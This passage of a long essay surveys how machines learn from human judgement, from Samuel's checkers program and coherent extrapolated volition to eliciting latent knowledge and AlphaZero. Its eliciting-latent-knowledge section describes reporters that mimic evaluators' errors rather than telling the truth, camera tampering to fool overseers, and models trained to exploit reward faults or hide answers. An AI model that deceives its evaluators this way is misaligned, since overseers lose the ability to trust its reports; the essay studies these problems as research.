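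| Part of the program | Who or what determined it |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game | People |
| Piece advantage as an aim, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces | Samuel |
| The 38 candidate features | Samuel, partly from players' lore and partly by accident |
| The procedure for changing weights | Samuel, who revised it after the first tests |
| Which 16 features to use | The program |
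| The sign and size of each weight | The program |
| The moves in a game | The program |

In a first series of 28 games, Samuel's checkers program played extremely poorly for the first seven, but by the end people were describing it as a better-than-average player. It still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to beat the person who wrote its program. This was a modest achievement, because by his own later admission he was not a very good player.

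In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel added learning from recorded games between masters, which gave him about 250,000 positions. For each feature, the program counted how many alternative moves gave the feature a lower value than the master's move did (L) and how many gave it a higher one (H). The feature's weight was (L − H)/(L + H). For example, if a feature was lower for 700 alternatives and higher for 300, its weight would be 0.4.

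Samuel also replaced the sum with tables that gave a value to each combination of features, because a feature may matter only when another is present. To compare how well each method matched the masters, he used a similar measure, which is 1 when a program rates the master's move above every alternative. After about 184,000 moves, the tables reached 0.48, compared with 0.26 for the sum.

Samuel now used the masters' moves as training targets. He treated each recorded move as the only correct one, although he knew that some were mistakes and that other moves might be equally good. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that this training made the program play "more and more like the experts". He also admitted that even players below master level had learned to lead it into positions it handled very badly.

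In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his correspondence games against Samuel's checkers program and drew one hurried game in person. The program played better than Samuel but not as well as the players it was copying. We can't conclude that copying held it back, because the computer was slow and Samuel still chose the features the program used to judge positions. The best players had advised him on these features, but they couldn't explain most of what they knew in terms he could use. He never found a good way for the program to invent its own features. AlphaZero later surpassed the best programs at chess and Go without learning from any human games.

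### The exchange in *Science*

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He used the checkers program as evidence, writing that people who had played against it said it showed originality in both its tactics and the weights behind its strategy.

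Wiener worried mostly about speed. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has acted, when their criticism is useless. He imagined a factory owner who sets his bottle-making machinery for maximum production and goes bankrupt, because by the time he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier, the factory is full of bottles he can't sell. A machine that learned strategy from war games might similarly win on points but destroy its own nation in the process. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want.

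Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He attributes any intentions a machine seems to have to the programmer, either directly or as lesser intentions derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

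Much of this is compatible with what Wiener wrote. Wiener was concerned with how well a machine does its task and whether people can tell in time what it will do, while Samuel was concerned with where its aims come from. The bottle factory illustrates both points, since it outruns its owner while pursuing the aim he gave it. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that the danger was essentially people's "intellectual laziness", and Samuel could have agreed. But they disagreed about how much harm would follow, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) Samuel called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified.

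But "nothing comes out which has not been put in" covers more than aims. If it means that a machine cannot produce anything its programmer did not already know, Samuel's program refutes it, since Samuel wrote in 1959 that the correct signs and weights of the features were unknown. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports Samuel's explanation that the machine won only through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. That may be true, but a person who spent those years on the arithmetic would know more about checkers afterwards.

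The sentence might instead mean that everything the machine does follows from its program and its data. That is true, but it doesn't limit how good the results can be. The digits of pi follow from a short rule, and so does every proof from a given set of axioms, including proofs that nobody has found.

Samuel's point is strongest about aims. His program learned to pursue some features, but only while they predicted a better score, and it could not change the value of pieces because Samuel had fixed that term. This is evidence about only one design, so it does not show that a machine's aims must always be its maker's.

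Piece advantage was also only a means of winning. A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent without a move, and extra pieces usually help. A program that knew only the rules could have learned from wins and losses how much a piece is worth, and could have corrected its author if he had been wrong. Wiener arranged machines in levels, starting with those whose weights never change, then those that improve their weights from a record of past games. According to Burck, Samuel expected machines to modify their own rules, and even the way they modified them, but insisted that people would first have to show them how.

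The scorer's ratings play the same role in the melody system as piece advantage did in checkers. The composer program might discover a pattern that listeners love and no human composer has used, but it could not find out by the same method that the ratings are wrong, because it learns only from them. In checkers, anyone who doubts the value of a piece can check it against who wins. People disagree about whether there is anything similar to check listeners' ratings against.

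Samuel acknowledged one exception to his argument when he told Burck that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people. He said that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In 1959 he had contrasted his own method with networks that start from random connections and learn through reward and punishment, which he considered a long way from practical use. Today's language models and song generators descend from those networks. They have no separate term for their aim like the one Samuel protected, because training shapes the whole network at once. The checkers program is therefore a poor guide to whether they could have aims of their own, though this difference does not show that they do.

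### The parity reply

Samuel ended his argument by writing that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two early researchers in artificial intelligence, were willing to accept something close to the second view. Burck reports that they argued a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, because genes program him at birth and everything afterwards depends on how he absorbs and uses what he encounters in life.

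We can call this the parity reply, because it applies the same standard to people and machines. It does not depend on Newell and Simon's view of the will. People learn much of their taste and morality from other people's examples, as Turing's remark about the planted seed suggests. Yet both have changed over the generations. Early medieval theorists classed the musical interval of a third as a dissonance, but later European composers built their harmony on it. Many societies that once accepted slavery came to condemn it. These changes could not have happened if learning from examples permanently tied learners to their teachers' judgements. So learning from human examples cannot by itself stop a machine from moving beyond human judgement.

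Zhang and Kreiman make a similar comparison in *Beauty is in the eye of the machine* (2021), which discusses a neural network that predicted how much people would like paintings. The network needed examples rated by people, but Zhang and Kreiman add that people probably learn to judge art from examples too, which come from parents, teachers and social media.

The parity reply shows that learners can depart from their teachers, but not every departure is an improvement. Most people now think condemning slavery corrected a mistake, whereas hardly anyone would say that a medieval listener who disliked thirds was mistaken in the same way. If a machine's taste drifted as far as European harmony did, the parity reply would give us no reason to call the new taste better than ours.

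The reply also assumes that a machine has everything people used to change their judgements, but people used more than examples. Burck's article lists what a creative person brings to his work besides intellect, including an overactive thyroid, superstitions, neuroses and whatever he has been drinking, none of which he learned from a teacher. Babies cry at a sudden loud noise before anyone teaches them to, and people are born with responses to sweetness and pain, though training can modify them.

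Feelings matter because they give a pupil evidence that does not come from the teacher. A student whose teachers all admire a certain sonata may find that it bores her. She can conclude that she has missed something or that her teachers are wrong, and when enough students decide their teachers are wrong, a new style sometimes begins. If the composer program learns only from predicted ratings, it has nothing comparable to her boredom, so when the scorer overrates loud tunes, the program writes louder ones.

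People also live with the consequences of their moral rules. Someone harmed by a rule has a reason to object to it, even if everyone taught him that it was just. Enslaved people could tell that something was wrong without a new theory of ethics, and their resistance and testimony helped to change other people's minds. The nearest equivalent in Samuel's program was the result of a game, which could count against a set of weights regardless of the program's own estimates. An outcome reward can do the same for a modern system in mathematics or programming. But a model that gives moral advice does not suffer when the advice is bad, and it learns from the harm only if somebody reports it and developers train on the report.

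A defender of parity can answer that machines receive much of this evidence second-hand. Language models learn from memoirs by people who had escaped slavery, complaints about dull concerts and arguments in which one side gave way. Most living people also know about slavery only from records, and they can still judge it. This answer is good for harms that somebody felt and wrote about, but weaker for harms that nobody has yet recognised or that fall on those who cannot describe them, such as infants and animals. People can sometimes notice such harms directly, by looking at the person or animal being harmed and feeling disturbed.

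Zhang and Kreiman suggest giving a model experiences closer to our own. They imagine models that "grow up" playing with toys and watching Disney films, and that might then show aesthetic preferences without learning them from examples people have rated. But people's preferences also depend on their bodies and on what tires or comforts them, so a model with different senses, or one that never tired, could have the same experiences and develop different preferences.

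## Human values as a target for learning, 2004 to 2021

A machine learning system that treats every human value judgement as correct can only reproduce those judgements. To improve on them, it must treat some as mistaken, but a record of the judgements does not show which. If a student finds a sonata boring and her teachers admire it, for example, the record does not show who is wrong. The system's designers have to specify which judgements are mistaken or build in an assumption that identifies them. Even averaging, which removes noise, assumes that the differences between judges are errors.

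### What people would want if they knew more

One early proposal was to aim at the judgements people would make if they were wiser. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduced it with an example. Fred wanted a diamond that was in one of two boxes, and he asked for box A because he wrongly guessed it was there. A friend who knew the diamond was in box B would not help Fred by giving him box A, because what Fred wanted was the diamond. Yudkowsky called this deeper wish Fred's volition. He proposed that a very powerful AI should work out humanity's volition and act on it.

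To do so, the AI would model people as they would be after four changes:

1. They know more. Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B.
2. They think faster. Somebody who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler one.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the decision, so it is not part of his volition.
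4. They have grown up further together. The model includes people arguing with and influencing one another, because nobody forms their values alone.

The AI then looks for wishes that the improved people share. Strength and consistency count as well as numbers, so a weak and self-contradictory preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and consistent one held by 10 per cent. If the results are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. People's wishes also apply to the procedure itself, so people could exclude some of their desires from it or replace it altogether.

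Lewis's ideal conditions and Firth's ideal observer were accounts of what value is, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that a computer could run. The procedure's target is idealised judgement, by which things that nearly everyone now accepts could be wrong. Yudkowsky compares the present with the time when slavery seemed normal, and suggests that later generations might be as shocked by keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school as we are by slavery.

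Yudkowsky also considered wishes that people could not recognise as their own. In his example, our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with more. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to preview the outcome and approve or reject it. But he worried about giving people in the past a veto over the future, since many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. A judge's horror could mean either that the extrapolation had gone wrong or that it had found a real moral improvement.

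The four changes can give a person different volitions depending on the order in which they are made. A listener might dislike opera but wish she loved it, because she thinks opera lovers are wise. If the procedure first gives her the facts, she learns that opera lovers are no wiser than other people and drops the wish. If it first makes her the person she wishes to be, she comes to love opera, and learning the same facts afterwards doesn't change that.

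Yudkowsky admitted that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, each best by its own criterion. He was willing to accept this "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". But somebody has to judge which places are nice. People asked to choose an idealisation would have to use either their present judgement, which the procedure is supposed to correct, or their idealised judgement, which they cannot consult until they have chosen an idealisation.

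The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game can end. Much of the difference comes from how they live, and giving both the same facts might not remove it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that people's flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions the assumption that a hypothetical ideal state reflects people's values more truly than their messy present preferences do. That assumption is much harder to accept when the improved person no longer cares about anything the actual person cares about than it is for Fred and the diamond, where Fred would agree as soon as he opened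 the box.

*Position* (2026) accepts an idealised target but objects that Yudkowsky's is "volitional all the way down", meaning that the only test of correctness is what people would want. If idealised people approved of well-meant deception, the AI would deceive us. *Position* therefore requires accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules whatever people would want, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them. These requirements let us check a machine against something besides human approval, but they apply to means and don't settle which goals are worth having.

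### Why a more accurate model is not enough

An AI that extrapolates from people's present values first has to find out what those values are. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to do this by looking for a reward that would explain people's behaviour.

In the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano simplified the problem of inferring what a person wants as far as he could. He supposed that we had unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations, which would leave no data to collect or behaviour to predict. Christiano thought that even then, nobody knew how to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants in general.

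A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. To make better decisions than the person, the machine also needs a model of which parts of the person's behaviour are errors. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" because it determines what the machine should discard and keep.

A simple model of human error can work for a narrow task. A driver mostly does what gets him to his destination, so we can treat his lapses as random. Christiano doubted that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and he thought the most likely principled account of what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not what we want to know.

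### Two readings of one listener

Suppose a listener often chooses between song A, which she has known for years, and song B, which is fairly new to her. She picks A 70 per cent of the time. The melody system's formula for the probability that she picks A, σ(R(A) − R(B)) with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), gives 0.7 when R(A) − R(B) is about 0.85. On this reading, she likes A slightly more, and her choices of B are noise.

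But familiarity might influence her choices without adding to her enjoyment. If we add a term f for this influence, the probability of choosing A becomes σ(R(A) − R(B) + f). If she likes B more by 0.5 and f is 1.35, the total is still 0.85, and she still picks A 70 per cent of the time.

| Reading | Liking for A minus liking for B | Bias towards the familiar song | Chance of choosing A | Song to recommend |
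|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild liking for A, with noise | +0.85 | 0 | 70% | A |
| Liking for B, with a familiarity bias | −0.50 | +1.35 | 70% | B |
| Liking for B, with a habit of choosing what she likes less | −0.85 | 0 | 70% | B |

Ten thousand more choices between the same songs would make the 70 per cent figure more precise but would not show which of these readings is right. The company's usual formula has no term for familiarity, so by using it the company has already assumed that the listener prefers A.

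The company could try to test this by playing B until she knows both songs equally well, which should reduce f to zero. She should then still choose A 70 per cent of the time if she simply likes it, but only about 38 per cent of the time if familiarity was misleading her.

Suppose she chooses it 38 per cent of the time. The company can conclude that exposure affects her choices, but someone could still argue that her early choices showed her true preference for A, and that her later ones are mistakes because weeks of repetition wore down her resistance to a dull song. The experiment shows what she chooses in each condition, but we still have to decide which condition shows what she values.

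### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents her values, and a planner p, which represents everything that turns her values into actions, including her biases. Together these produce her behaviour, written π:

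p(R) = π

The machine is given a person's complete behaviour, π, and has to infer their reward function, R, and the planner, p, that turns R into π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless. Watching the person in more situations does not help, since π already covers every situation.

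When many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and three absurd accounts need almost nothing more:

- The person values nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
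- At every moment, she values exactly the action she takes, so she never makes a mistake.
- At every moment, she dislikes the action she takes more than any alternative, and she always does the worst thing available.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of a person's values from its opposite. If we reverse all her values and assume she pursues the opposite of what she values, we predict the same behaviour with a program of about the same length. In the reversed account, for example, the listener keeps choosing the song she likes less.

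Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, though they did not prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to state the size of each bias like this in each situation. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

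A machine with a wrong account of a person's values can serve that person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the value lost by not following the best policy. If the machine knows nothing about the person's planner, the process that turns values into actions, then for any policy the machine follows, some possible set of values would make its regret at least half of the worst possible.

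People infer one another's values all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can derive them from observed behaviour alone. So a machine can infer values from behaviour if it starts with suitable assumptions.

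A language model can pick up many such assumptions from text, since people write about regretting a purchase or liking a song only because it reminds them of school. But writing is also behaviour, and treating these remarks as honest and well informed is itself a normative assumption. The model may also learn the mistaken beliefs people share about their own errors. Research cited by Armstrong and Mindermann found that people have blind spots about their own biases.

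Recent methods make different assumptions about error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns to infer rewards from examples of poor behaviour, so nobody has to write an error model by hand. It cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward function. But supervised training needs cases in which the true reward is known, such as a computer game whose designer can supply it, and nobody has a record of what the listener truly values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method with the wrong model of behaviour can still return a definite reward that is not the person's own.

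People's values may also change while a system is inferring them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what they like, as our listener is with song B. The earlier methods it reviews for modelling people's mistakes assumed that behaviour follows a fixed pattern. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes discovering what people want from deciding which of their wants, interests or values should be the target, and argues that the target may change. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), preferences have several layers, and it is unclear which has authority. A person may want a song now, want to be less dependent on music while working, and want to become a musician. A service that played song A until its listeners wanted nothing else would satisfy their preferences only because it had produced them.

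### Reporting what it knows or what a person would believe

One of Yudkowsky's four changes was that people would know more. Sometimes the machine may already have the knowledge they lack, and the problem is then to get that knowledge out of it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond.

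An AI guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery in ways too complicated for people to follow. The AI's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan, and people judge whether the forecast looks good. But some plans let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. To forecast the false picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent what really happens, so it seems to contain information that people watching the video lack.

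The researchers consider adding a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developers train the reporter to match people's answers in cases that people understand, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases that people cannot check.

At least two kinds of reporter could result. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's representation of the diamond's location into ordinary language. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

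| Case | Diamond really there? | Human answer | Direct translator | Human simulator | Which does training favour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People understand what happened | No | No | No | No | Neither |
| People make a mistake in the training data | No | Yes | No | Yes | Human simulator |
| Undetectable tampering after training | No | Yes | No | Yes | No training signal |

Suppose people answer all 1,000 training cases correctly. If the predictor is also right, both reporters score 1,000, so training does not favour the honest one, the direct translator. If people answer ten cases wrongly, the human simulator still scores 1,000 by copying their mistakes, while the direct translator scores 990.

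Harder training cases would separate the two, provided someone knew the answers. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways of getting them:

- **A person runs the vault and tries to fool the other watchers.** She knows which of a hundred software flaws she used, even if they would never think of it. But a reporter could simulate a more careful watcher who checks for all hundred.
- **AI assistants help people to understand more.** The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that this help can produce. The predictor may still know things that people could learn only with far more computing power than it took to train.
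- **People adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions.** That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people could not use it to answer the question.

The first two improve the simulated judge, but they don't train the reporter to stop simulating one. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show only that failure is possible. They thought a reporter might well learn to translate, because most of the computation needed to understand the situation already happens in the predictor.

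Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. They define an honest answer as the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. If the people or programs evaluating a system make errors that it can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under that training will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no errors during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. The second result applies to methods that do not distinguish between systems that perform equally well. It does not rule out a method that favours honest systems on some other basis, perhaps by examining how they work inside. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the problem that the system may have no concept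 of a diamond.

Some researchers have tried telling the model about the evaluator's faults. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, then ask the trained model to answer for an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased articles, the model was even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels. The original model, which had not been trained on the slanted articles, scored 82 per cent. Harris and colleagues treat these results as only a rough indication because the AI judge that did the scoring was closely related to the system that wrote the training articles.

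In their other experiment, models checked sums under a reward that encouraged them to accept wrong answers. With labels for how easily the evaluator could be swayed, average accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent, but three of the nine training runs failed to learn the intended behaviour. The labels supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, because someone has to know how the evaluator goes wrong. Such labels could help with a bias towards familiar songs if the company already knew it was a bias.

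*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate "honest persona" that reports on the model's own conduct. It was tested on a benchmark from Anthropic that uses a model trained to exploit invented faults in its reward. The persona detected the hidden behaviour with 96 per cent accuracy, though some of that accuracy came from shortcuts in the training data. *MechELK* (2026) looks for knowledge in a model's internal activity, and its test cases include models trained to give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. Researchers can mark the answers in such tests because they know what the model is hiding, which they would not if a model discovered something that nobody else knew.

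*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that capable models are fairly consistent about what they seem to believe. The study inferred a model's underlying belief from many of its responses, then asked the model for a single probability. For the best models, that probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to question a model directly, but a consistent human simulator could pass the same test, because the study infers the belief from the model's own outputs.

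Christiano and colleagues chose to consider only plain facts, such as whether a diamond is in a room. It is less clear that the two kinds of reporter differ on questions of taste. If beauty is a matter of how suitable listeners respond, a system that correctly simulates those listeners gives the right answer to "Is this melody beautiful?" If Deutsch is right that beauty is objective, the two reporters could give different answers, and listeners' ratings would not show which kind of reporter the system was.

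Moral questions often involve both facts and values. Suppose a charity's reports look excellent but its money never reaches anyone. A system that reports what it has learned could tell donors, whose own standards would then probably lead them to withdraw their support. But if the money does reach people and the donors disagree about whether to help a few people a great deal or many people a little, they may already have all the relevant facts.

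## Games: from human moves to self-play, 2016 to 2025

The rules of a board game determine the result, whereas two donors who have all the relevant facts can still disagree about whom to help, and later events may never show that either was wrong. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A program can work out the winner without asking anyone, so researchers could stop training on human games, keep the human standard of winning, and see what changed.

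### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, still learned from people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes its two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each possible move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), the researchers first trained AlphaGo to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play against itself and learn from the results. During a match, it combined the networks with a search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016 it won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

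On the thirty-seventh move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in a fairly empty area on the right of the board. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human player choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. It puzzled the commentators and, at first, Fan Hui, who was by then advising DeepMind. After about ten seconds he saw how it connected with AlphaGo's 18 stones already on the board, and he called it beautiful. *Our creative, beautiful, unpredictable machines* quotes a press report in which the professional Michael Redmond called it "a creative move". In Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, one of the two professional commentators praised the "great beauty" of AlphaGo's opening in that game.

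The figure of 1 in 10,000 was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search rated the resulting positions highly. It predicted human choices but used a different standard for its own, like the radio programmer who knows which songs will be hits and dislikes them. But that standard was only the chance of winning.

The professionals' change of mind is harder to interpret. Perhaps they came to see a beauty they had missed because of tradition, or perhaps they admired the move because they realised it was strong. Strength and beauty are hard to separate in these games, since a daring move that loses usually looks like a blunder. Either way, the judgement of beauty came from the professionals, because neither of AlphaGo's networks estimated it.

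### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without any human games. It started with only the rules and a reward for winning, as The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* explains. Its single network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) sets out the method, which repeats a cycle:

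1. The program searches ahead from the current position many times. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Q is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has passed through the position, n is how often it has tried the move, and c is a constant.
2. It plays a move, favouring those the search tried most often. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
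3. It records the result as z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards π, the share of the search's tries that each move received, and its value moves towards z. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the error for each position is (z − v)² − Σ π log P.
5. The adjusted network guides the next search.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.1 and 60 tries, so its total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/61, or about 0.20. Move B has a probability of 0.05 and an average value of 0.3 after 4 tries, so its total is 0.3 + 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.40, and the search tries B next. If B gets 62 per cent of the tries by the end, the training target for its probability is 0.62 instead of 0.05. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player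 goes on to win, the squared error is 0.64.

AlphaGo Zero's search improves on its network's first estimate by looking further ahead, and the results of finished games correct both. Samuel's checkers program also learned from its own deeper searches, but Samuel had to set a fixed value for extra pieces to keep the learning on course, while AlphaGo Zero had no human-assigned values for any position.

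Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had trained for three days, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). With longer training, it reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human Go player has been rated above 3,900. A player with that rating should win roughly one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero, although ratings earned against people and against programs are not strictly comparable.

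In the 2017 paper, the researchers also tested the effect of human examples more directly by training a second network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. This network played better than the self-taught one at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But within a day of training, the self-taught network was beating it. Since the networks had the same design, the difference must have come mainly from what they were trained on. Imitation doesn't always limit a program to its teachers' level, however. Later chess models trained only on weak players' games could play better than those players.

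Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard elements of Go strategy, as well as finding new ones. DeepMind then used the same method for AlphaZero, which taught itself chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. This suggests that those concepts reflect the game as well as the habits of the people who play it. Deutsch's argument about flowers has the same form, but in chess we can also check whether a concept helps a player to win.

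### What Go players learned

AlphaGo Zero's results do not show whether people could learn from it, because a program can win without anyone understanding how. After his defeat, Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) quote him at the start of *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, a study of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021.

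Shin and colleagues measured the quality of each move with KataGo, another superhuman Go program. If KataGo's best move gave a 50 per cent chance of winning and the professional's move gave 47 per cent, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100. They measured novelty by how early a game's sequence of moves differed from every earlier game in their records. Quality changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply, and games began to differ from earlier ones sooner.

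Before AlphaGo, professionals' new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so new moves were only 0.09 points worse on average.

Players seem to have learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, rather than just memorising the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues found that the professionals' moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, had improved as well. So had moves 21 to 50, even though 99 per cent of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the line the machine rated best.

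*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence than timing alone that AI caused the improvement. Players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. However, KataGo supplied the measure of quality, so players who learned to favour the moves it rates highly would score well even where it was wrong. But actual games test the programs' ratings, and anyone who thinks KataGo overrates a move can try to beat it.

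### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Professionals could have improved by rediscovering old ideas. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. Whenever AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, they looked for a list of numbers v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

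v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step of the two lines. Here z⁺ is the network's activity on the preferred line and z⁻ is its activity on the inferior one. A suitable v picks out something that is more present when AlphaZero is carrying out its plan. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had not yet learned the concept, could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts consistently better than human games did.

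Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

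Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for that concept, but solved two of the four that followed.

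The longer 2023 version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also describes a failure. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught a concept that involved prioritising space on the board over material, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new one afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted more familiar strategies.

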